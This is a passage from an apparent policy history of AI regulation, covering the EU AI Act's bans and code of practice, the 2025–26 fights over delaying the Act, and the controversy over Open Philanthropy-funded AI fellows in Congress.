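They lost most of what they wanted on policing. Under the final text, police may use real-time identification for three purposes:

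- to find missing people, or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a foreseeable terrorist attack
- to find a suspect in one of the crimes listed in an annex, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Police may use real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. Before they start, they must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can begin at once and ask for permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

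None of these exceptions applies in a country until its own parliament passes a law allowing it, and that law can be stricter than Article 5. Every member state therefore starts with a ban, and rights groups that lost in Brussels can make the same case again to national parliaments.

Other gaps are harder to close. Article 5 bans police from using real-time identification but doesn't ban the sale of the systems, although its other bans cover sale too. It leaves shops and stadiums that scan their customers' faces to the EU's general data protection law. Retrospective identification counts only as high-risk. Under Article 26, police who search recordings for a known suspect need permission within 48 hours, but they don't need it to identify a possible suspect for the first time. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, including these, to December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's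 *Artificial Intelligence*.

The ban on predictive policing applies to predictions that a person will commit a crime if they are based "solely" on profiling. Police can't treat a teenager as a likely burglar just because a program has profiled him, but they can use the program to support an officer's judgement that he was involved in a burglary if that judgement already rests on verifiable facts connected with the crime. The ban covers only predictions about people, so it doesn't apply to software that predicts which streets will have burglaries.

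Migrants' rights groups gained the least. Article 5 has no ban aimed at migration control, and because the final text omits Parliament's clause on borders, border agencies may use emotion recognition on asylum seekers.

The Act also excludes any system used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private company runs it. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* cites the Commission's example of a company that must still comply because it offers an identification system for both policing and national security.

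### Where the safety groups were

No safety group was among the nine organisations that drafted the 2021 statement or the four that led the statement on migration, though safety groups may have signed either one.

In the Future of Life Institute's main paper for the final negotiations, Brakel and Uuk took no position on any of the Article 5 bans. They mentioned biometrics twice, both times in connection with other proposals. They wanted general-purpose AI to undergo the kind of outside assessment that legislators envisaged for real-time identification, and they supported consulting a new AI Office before the Commission extended outside assessment to other high-risk systems.

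The Future Society's work on the Act in 2023 was about institutions and general-purpose AI. It had a plan for three tiers, and the Ada Lovelace Institute cites two of its other papers, *Giving Agency to the AI Act* and the then forthcoming *Blueprint for an AI Office*, on how the EU should organise enforcement. These papers show where The Future Society put its effort, but they do not prove that it had no view on face recognition.

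Rights and safety groups were in contact throughout this period. Access Now, EDRi, Panoptykon and Bits of Freedom, which had all helped draft the 2021 statement, signed the October 2022 letter on general-purpose AI with FLI and The Future Society. The rights groups thus worked with safety groups on that part of the Act, but led the fight over surveillance without them.

Specialisation explains a good deal of why the safety groups did so little on surveillance. Brakel and Uuk wrote about the subjects they knew, which were general-purpose AI and the body that would enforce the rules on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute had done research on face recognition, but the Article 5 bans were not among its five priorities for the same negotiations either. An organisation can care about surveillance and still leave the lobbying to the groups that know most about it.

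But specialisation doesn't explain everything. Even a group without the expertise to draft a clause on predictive policing could write one sentence supporting somebody else's. Brakel and Uuk also went beyond general-purpose AI when they proposed changing the test for high-risk systems to include harm to "society as a whole", and gave Cambridge Analytica's targeting of voters as an example.

Brakel and Uuk may have thought the bans were secure. They called the Parliament and Council texts "a solid foundation", Parliament had adopted its long list of bans a month earlier, and more than a hundred organisations were defending it. This is plausible, but they did not give it as a reason, and it would have been a poor one because the Council had not accepted Parliament's list and the police exceptions were still unsettled.

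The paper only partly supports the least charitable explanation, which is indifference. Brakel and Uuk wrote that general-purpose AI was amplifying discrimination and further marginalising disadvantaged communities, which is close to what the rights groups were saying. But they used the point to argue for rules on developers rather than limits on the police. That suggests to me different priorities more than a lack of concern, though the practical result was much the same for an organisation trying to keep face recognition out of railway stations.

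### Enforcement, and the new bans of 2026

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain the bans but do not bind the courts. Authorities could enforce the bans from 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

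The Future of Privacy Forum found that a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. Some companies may have withdrawn products before then, but the authorities were also slow to organise. Ireland published a bill in February 2026 that would split enforcement among at least four bodies. The central bank would police banned practices in finance, the Workplace Relations Commission would handle emotion recognition at work, and the media and data protection regulators would share much of the rest. Wider enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

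By then the EU had added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Neither ban was in the Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act. France and Spain pushed for a ban on sexual deepfakes, with support from Germany and Slovakia, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban*. The scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, probably changed the politics, and Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) links it to the new rules.

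Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures*, 2026). The bans have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

They work differently from the bans on surveillance. Under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the law if it sells a system intended to make such images, or a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards and that users can foreseeably and repeatedly get to make them. Safeguards might include cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse, or filtering its output. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the images.

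This puts much of the responsibility on providers, as both camps had wanted for general-purpose AI in October 2022. The Commission's guidelines had already applied Article 5 to general-purpose systems and made providers responsible for not releasing ones that are "reasonably likely" to behave in a banned way. But the amendment left every clause on biometrics and policing, including the exceptions, as it was in 2024, so it did not advance the campaigners' original cause.

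## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI and the moves to delay the Act, 2024 to 2026

Legislators left the details of the AI Act's duties on systemic risk to a code of practice. Ethics and safety groups had both wanted duties on developers, but the code's drafters still had to decide which harms those duties would cover.

### What the code is and who wrote it

The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Companies that sign it commit to a set of measures, which they can cite when the Commission's AI Office asks how they are complying. Others have to show compliance another way.

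The drafters wrote that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, give a company a legal presumption of compliance, as Marcelin (2026) explains in the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, so the code was the closest thing to a standard for those models.

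Drafting of the code began in September 2024. The AI Office chose 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the text and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, chaired the group on technical measures against systemic risk. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance. People close to the safety camp therefore helped write the code, though as individuals and not as delegates of any organisation.

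The finished code has three chapters. According to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models in the upper tier, where the Act's compute threshold places the largest models. The code's chairs assumed this chapter would cover 5 to 15 companies.

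### The two lists in the third draft

In the third draft, published in March 2025, the chairs named four risks that every provider in the upper tier would have to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- cyber offence
- loss of human control over a model
- harmful manipulation of large numbers of people.

The code's drafters put the other risks in an appendix of optional ones. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, found that the appendix included child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, major accidents, environmental damage, and risks to privacy and freedom of expression. It also included discrimination, which had been on the compulsory list in the previous draft.

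A provider had to assess an optional risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The second condition rules out many everyday harms. For example, if a new model can make sexual images of real people but much weaker models already could, the provider can argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and choose not to assess it, however many people use the new model.

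The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, described in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) the safeguards a harm lost if it was left off the compulsory list. For each compulsory risk, a provider had to define tiers of severity, including one it would treat as unacceptable, which amounts to a red line. Providers also had to bring in external assessors before release, but the assessors would look only at the risks the provider had selected, so nobody had to examine the ones it had left out.

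Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors used R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example. By DeepSeek's account, R1 fell below the Act's compute threshold, but the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk because of how many people used it. Several data protection authorities were already investigating DeepSeek over privacy. Lazaro Cabrera and her colleagues argued that the company could still have signed the draft code while doing very little about privacy and nothing about bias.

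### The letters of March and April 2025

A week after CDT published its critique, people who had negotiated the Act protested too. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, dated 25 March, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, that dealing with risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary". They said this "was never the intention" of the 2023 deal. The eight signatories included Parliament's lead negotiator and the former Spanish minister who had led for the Council.

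A civil-society letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, followed within days. Its 16 signatories include CDT Europe, the children's-rights group 5Rights, ARTICLE 19, Avaaz, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the European Writers' Council. The 5Rights Foundation copy that circulated in April has the same text and signatories.

Two safety-minded organisations, The Future Society and the Swiss think tank Pour Demain, also signed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not, but neither did EDRi or Access Now, so we can't take its absence as a sign of indifference. Of the ten organisations behind the October 2022 letter on general-purpose AI, only The Future Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law signed this one.

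The signatories answered three arguments for the draft. One was that it made compliance easy, because many AI companies already had safety frameworks built around similar risks. The signatories replied that this overlap was the problem, because by their count only one of the company frameworks the drafters had cited seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material.

Another argument was that other rules would cover these harms, either the Act's own rules on AI systems or laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act. CDT examined the alternatives and found gaps in each. A product can run on one of the largest models without counting as high-risk, so the high-risk duties don't apply to it. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. And a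 small company often can't fix a fault inside someone else's model, as both camps had argued in 2022. The Ada Lovelace Institute's director, Gaia Marcus, compared models to car engines, which regulators test once instead of certifying every vehicle that contains one.

The last argument was legal, and here the drafters had a better case than their critics allowed. Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that both is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact, for example on fundamental rights. Benifei and his colleagues quoted the part about fundamental rights but didn't address the capabilities requirement. But recital 110 lists discrimination and threats to privacy as examples of systemic risk, and it would be odd for legislators to give examples that their own definition excluded.

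CDT tried to get round the problem by arguing that some discrimination does come from advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models processed African-American English better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers. That would satisfy the drafters' test for this kind of bias, but not for intimate images or leaked personal data.

### What the safety groups said

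No safety group appears to have publicly defended moving fundamental rights to the optional list. The closest thing to support is the *Safety and Security Framework* from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. This template shows what a company's risk policy might look like under the third draft, and uses the draft's four compulsory risks. But METR's staff cautioned that it did not represent their view of an ideal framework, so it shows little more than that they found the draft usable.

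The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter were less neutral. When the final code came out in July 2025, they issued a statement, included in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, warning that hundreds of models might cross the compute threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models and to say that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". By contrast, CDT had asked for a test based on how many people a model affects.

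The draft's critics found support in one document from the safety side, the *International AI Safety Report*, an international expert review of the evidence that Bengio had also led. The civil-society signatories quoted its finding that biased outputs, privacy violations and sexual abuse material were "already well established" harms of general-purpose AI.

### The final code

The chairs changed the lists before the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. The same four risks remain compulsory and are now called specified systemic risks. For other risks, a procedure replaces the optional appendix. The provider must list the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, considering a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It then decides which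 of the listed risks are systemic.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The four named risks | Always assess | Always assess |
| Discrimination, privacy, sexual abuse material, intimate images | Assess only if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Always consider; assess fully if the provider finds them systemic |
| Test for "systemic" | Specific to high-impact capabilities | Same, plus a significant impact that can spread at scale |
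| Risk tiers | Compulsory only for the four | Needed for every systemic risk, but other criteria will do outside the four if tiers don't suit |

The critics got about half of what they wanted. A provider now has to consider discrimination, and if it finds a systemic risk of discrimination, it has to run evaluations and decide whether the risk is acceptable before release. But the code still includes the test that kept most rights harms out of the third draft, as an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk. A provider that wants to avoid the work can go through the procedure and conclude that nothing beyond the four risks qualifies. The AI Office would then have to decide whether to challenge that conclusion.

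### Why a list of risks divides the camps

In October 2022, ethics and safety groups asked for a general duty on providers. That duty would cover both anti-Muslim bias and biological weapons, so neither camp gave anything up by signing. A list of specific risks is different because each entry adds work for the provider. The final code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for evaluating most systemic risks, and the evaluators need expertise in the particular risk. An expert who can judge whether a model helps with nerve agents is unlikely to be the right person to test it for bias against asylum seekers.

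The chairs also needed companies to sign. The civil-society groups suspected the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code", and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reported that a participant in a drafting workshop had talked about cutting requirements so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. If the list has to be short, groups whose main concern is on it have less reason to campaign for additions, and groups whose concern was left out have a reason to question the existing entries.

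Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors wrote that harms to human rights were not "theoretical or long-term existential risks" but were already happening. Hugging Face went further in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, warning that if developers put their effort into the listed risks, those "more grounded in recent evidence" would probably go under-resourced. In March 2025 it called the compulsory categories a "fundamental issue" that would shut out smaller developers. As a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face also had a commercial interest in lighter duties.

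Still, the disagreement was mild. The civil-society groups wanted to add risks to the list and did not ask the chairs to remove loss of control, which is presumably why The Future Society could sign. Under a general duty, a company that can choose which risks to examine will be tempted to choose the easy ones. The signatories made the same complaint about the optional list. A longer compulsory list would have addressed it, but would have meant more work for providers and probably fewer signatures on the code.

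### Defending the Act against delay

The ethics and safety groups faced a more urgent problem on 3 July 2025, when nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year pause, or "clock-stop", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The pause would cover the rules on high-risk systems, due in August 2026, and those on general-purpose models, due within a month. Euronews' *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (2025) names ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral among the companies.

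Six days later, 43 organisations and nine individuals replied in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), CDT Europe, EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC drafted it, according to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025). The signatories included Access Now, Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch, the European Public Service Union and The Future Society, but again not FLI.

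Groups unite more easily against a threat to the whole Act than over a list of risks, because everyone who wants any part of the law loses if it is suspended. Groups in the United States found the same when Congress considered preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. But the European coalition was mostly rights and consumer groups, and The Future Society was the only signatory that was clearly a safety group.

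The main dispute was about technical standards. Companies said they could not comply with the high-risk rules without the standards, which were late. EDRi and the other signatories replied that industry representatives were mainly responsible for the delay because they dominated the committees writing the standards. The signatories may well have been right, but the standards were still not ready. The standards bodies had missed a deadline in April 2025 and went on to miss another in August.

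In another letter in September, 31 groups including EDRi and ARTICLE 19 asked the Commission to keep to the timetable, according to Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation*. In November, 127 civil-society organisations and unions called the Commission's plans the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history, according to epicenter.works' *Joint Open Letter on European Digital Omnibus*. EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard won protections for digital human rights* (2025) lists groups including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

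The Commission went ahead on 19 November 2025 with the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of proposed amendments to EU digital laws, including the AI Act. It would postpone the high-risk rules and delete a safeguard in Article 49(2). A company whose product falls in a high-risk area, such as hiring, can decide for itself that the product isn't high-risk. Article 49(2) requires the company to register that product in an EU database, where outsiders can question the decision.

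In February, sixty organisations, public authorities and individuals objected to deleting the safeguard, in EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026). The Commission's own staff had estimated that the deletion would save a company about €100, or two and a half hours' work, according to CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard*. The campaigners had made some headway by April, when Parliament and the Council both wanted to keep an entry in the database, but without the company's reason for exempting itself or the countries where it sold the product. In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), 41 organisations and experts called on legislators to restore the full requirement and reject the AI amendments altogether.

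Legislators adopted the changes anyway. The Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, and the regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Besides the delay and the new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, the regulation gives companies more room under data protection law to process personal data when looking for bias and expands the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

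The delay affected the two camps' priorities unequally. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The chief executives had also asked for a pause on the rules for general-purpose models, but those took effect on time in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. In December 2026, a company training one of the largest models therefore has to assess whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, while a company selling software that ranks job applicants has another year before the high-risk rules apply. Marcelin reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on providers' quality management, was out by October.

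## The dispute over Open Philanthropy-funded AI fellows in Washington

In October 2023, while EU negotiators were arguing over tiers for foundation models, a dispute began in Washington over who was advising Congress on AI. Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety work, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on long-term risks instead of rules that would restrain technology companies now.

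### The fellows and who paid them

A policy fellow is a specialist who works in a government office or think tank for a year or two, usually with outside funding. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation. Each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which summarizes Politico's findings. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just announced a plan for licensing AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other Open Philanthropy fellows worked for the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

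The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, ran the programme. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described it in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows took about ten weeks of part-time training, then talked to possible hosts until both sides agreed on a match. Horizon paid most of them $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000.

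The programme had started as Open Philanthropy's own. Open Philanthropy lists $2,869,940 for the first cohort, in 2022, and names all 15 fellows and their hosts. Only five worked in government, and only two of those in Congress, one for Heinrich and one for a Senate subcommittee on space and science. The other ten went to think tanks and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose European office later fought for the EU's code of practice to treat discrimination as a compulsory risk.

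Open Philanthropy spent far more on research institutions. It launched Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with $55 million in 2019, and gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million in 2023. The same people moved between these organisations. Zwetsloot had worked at CSET, and CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, had gone on to run RAND and sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In October 2023 Matheny told RAND staff that their analyses had informed new export controls and a White House action due the following week. If Open Philanthropy's money influenced federal policy that autumn, it may have done so more through RAND than through a few junior Senate staff.

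The arrangement was legal, which Lazzaro attributes to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The act lets people work temporarily for the government while an outside organisation, such as a nonprofit, pays their salaries. Scientific societies had run similar fellowships for years. Congress gets expertise it can't easily afford, but outsiders get to pay people who may help write the law. Open Philanthropy's page for 2022 applicants, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, lists "drafting legislation" and building coalitions among a congressional fellow's likely tasks.

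### Ties to the AI companies

Open Philanthropy had connections to OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that any federal AI law would affect. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

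Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. That description fits a fellow who has just left OpenAI better than it fits a biosecurity researcher. Zwetsloot said some of the former company staff were quite critical of their old employers because of what they had seen there.

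Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was separate from the foundation. He said Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own organisation and pay the fellows directly, according to The New American, a conservative magazine citing the Politico article. He denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Zwetsloot said he had run the project independently from the start, and that Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted to influence specific policies.

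These replies are more convincing for later cohorts than for the ones Politico wrote about. Open Philanthropy recruited the first two cohorts under its own name and according to its own priorities. In 2021 it sought applicants sufficiently aligned with its longtermist interests, and in 2022 it sought applicants aligned with its priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks. The 2022 programme page was more open, inviting people with "an interest in, experience with, or expertise relevant to" the long-term effects of these technologies. Expertise alone could therefore be enough, and the page did not require any particular view of AI risk.

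Horizon has since said that it does not screen applicants for ideological alignment. But a funder that picks people who already share its concerns can influence policy without giving them instructions. Such selection seems a likelier route for influence than Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic, since the fellows had no stake in them and could expect a career in policy whether or not Anthropic prospered.

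### Did present harms lose out?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Politico there was a push to make long-term risk "the only thing we should care about". He asked what such claims were based on and how likely the predicted disasters were. He and fellow critic Deborah Raji, who studies audits of AI systems at the University of California, Berkeley, were concerned that Congress has limited time for AI and that spending it on hypothetical catastrophes leaves less for biased hiring tools.

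Zwetsloot answered that fellows and their hosts set their own agenda. He chose examples that suited his case: one fellow who worked on auditing AI tools for equity, and another who helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks.

The bills are better evidence, and those from offices with fellows don't show much neglect of present harms. In July 2023 Heinrich, Young and Rounds were among the senators who introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would have given academic researchers access to computing power and data that only large companies could afford. The bill had little to do with catastrophe, and critics of corporate power could easily support it. In September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would have required licences for advanced general-purpose models, which many safety advocates wanted, but also for AI in high-risk uses such as face recognition.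 It would also have let people sue companies whose models violated their privacy or civil rights, and given children extra protection.

The Senate's AI Insight Forums, which Schumer ran with Heinrich, Rounds and Young, support the same conclusion. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests at nine sessions between September and December. The senators held separate sessions on jobs, elections, privacy and liability, and high-impact uses such as lending and health care. Only one session was mainly about "doomsday scenarios".

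Some fellows, however, did work on subjects their funder cared about. The Washington Examiner found two Horizon fellows whose profiles mentioned export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. One of the two had worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones when buying the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write the bill. National-security hawks also wanted such controls, so Banks had his own reasons to introduce it.

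This evidence can't settle the charge. Public bills don't show who drafted a clause or which proposals a senator's staff dropped. An office that already worries about catastrophic risk may also be more likely to ask for a Horizon fellow, so the fellow may not be the cause of its priorities. A proper test would compare similar offices with and without fellows, before and after the placements, using drafts and meeting records that Congress doesn't publish. The public record does rule out the strong version of the charge, that these offices worked on little besides long-term risk. By the end of 2024 Congress had passed neither a licensing law for advanced models nor a general law against discriminatory algorithms, so the safety groups had not won at the ethics groups' expense.

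### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Raji objected to licensing because of its effect on competition. Under a licensing system, a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases certain models. She argued that only some companies could cope with this requirement, and that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further".

OpenAI's Sam Altman had himself suggested licensing or registration when he testified to Congress in May 2023, which made the idea look worse to people who distrusted the industry. In *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (Los Angeles Times, 2023), Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, advised legislators to ask of every company proposal, "What will it mean for their profits?"

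Levine told Politico that rules on frontier models would do the opposite of what Raji feared. They would impose costs on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and spare start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems. Venkatasubramanian disagreed, arguing that any limit on who may work on risky AI would favour the companies already in the lead.

Whether Levine is right depends on which models the law covers. Suppose the tests, security and legal work for a licence cost $5 million. That adds 1% to the cost of a $500 million model, but 25% to the cost of a start-up's $20 million model. If a compute threshold exempts the start-up, it pays nothing, and Levine is right. But if the start-up later wants to challenge OpenAI with a model above the threshold, it will need permission from a regulator that OpenAI has dealt with for years. Levine's reply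 therefore doesn't hold for the potential rivals that a competitive market needs.

The objection also applies only to licensing. Providers in the EU's upper tier, for example, don't have to wait for permission. Complying still costs them money, but a regulator can't keep a newcomer out by delaying its application.

### Disclosure, and the fellows paid for by technology companies

Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship publicly and named the first cohort and their hosts, so Lazzaro's claim that it was "covertly wielding influence" is too strong. But a disclosure on a funder's website is easy to miss. A civil-rights lobbyist who met one of Heinrich's advisers would not necessarily have known who paid that adviser's salary, or thought to look it up.

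In December 2023 Politico reported on another group of fellows, this one backed by technology companies. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* relays Politico's finding that Microsoft, Google and other AI companies supported a programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which had sent six researchers to Senate offices.

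The conflict of interest is more direct in this case, because the companies would have to obey whatever law the senators wrote. The companies funded the fellows through AAAS, much as Open Philanthropy funded its fellows through Horizon. Anyone who thinks such an intermediary is or isn't enough protection in one case should probably think the same in the other. The December report also weakens the idea that Congress would have had neutral advice without Open Philanthropy's money, since senators would still have had to get much of their AI expertise from people paid by other outside funders.

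### Horizon and its funder since 2023

Horizon grew after the controversy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for donors, reports more than 50 placements and says that everyone who had finished the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. By the time of the Washington Examiner's 2025 article, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress, six with Democrats, and others at the White House and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. A notice at Rutgers invites applications to the fellowship from people who can start by August 2027.

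Horizon has since found the wide range of funders Zwetsloot had promised, but its income is not much easier to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million, nearly half of the total, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both pass on money for donors whose names need not appear in the filings, so outsiders can't check the interests behind it.

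Open Philanthropy no longer runs a fellowship of its own. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 because, it said, it now worked with many donors besides Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 and over twice that in 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) adds that the "radical transparency" suggested by the old name "didn't scale well". The new website shows a selection of each fund's grants instead of one central database.

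The foundation's leaders discussed changing its name in February and showed staff the new name in October. An attack on the foundation by David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, therefore can't have caused the change, although Fortune reported the attack eight days before the new name came out. It is unknown whether the Politico articles played any part.

### The charge comes back from the White House

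Sacks, a venture capitalist, had first targeted Anthropic. In October 2025 he accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that one company was behind the states' laws. Anthropic's Jack Clark replied that the company had learned from start-ups and wanted a federal standard.

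In November, Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). The figure came from the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had added up what Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried had given to study or reduce existential risk, so it includes research as well as advocacy. Sacks also cited polls in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the gap is very weak evidence of the donors' influence.

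An Open Philanthropy spokesperson answered that the organization backed "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wanted AI's benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better reply. He said people mostly worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about the extinction scenarios that the billionaires discuss. If donors had manufactured the public's fears, those fears would probably resemble the donors' own.

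In 2023, Raji and Venkatasubramanian suspected that safety money was protecting AI companies from regulation. Sacks later made the opposite complaint about much the same donors, saying that their money was producing too much regulation. Ethics groups that distrust those donors therefore found an unwelcome ally in a White House that wanted to override state AI laws, including laws on the harms those groups cared about most.

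Sacks left his White House post in early 2026, but the campaign continued. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council took over much of his work, including the push for federal preemption, according to *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026). In September, senior Trump administration figures attacked effective altruism by name (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The same week, Mizell (2026) reported in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion push on AI. Crozier (2026) extended the accusation to organisations that Anthropic's allies support, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Critics of the administration called its attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI (Forlini,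 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

The original worry about conflicts of interest has become harder to dismiss. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave of safety funding at $40 billion a year and reported that it depended on two IPOs. If AI companies' share prices determine how much safety groups can spend, those groups will have a financial reason to want the companies to do well, whatever they think of the companies' models.

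## California's SB 1047

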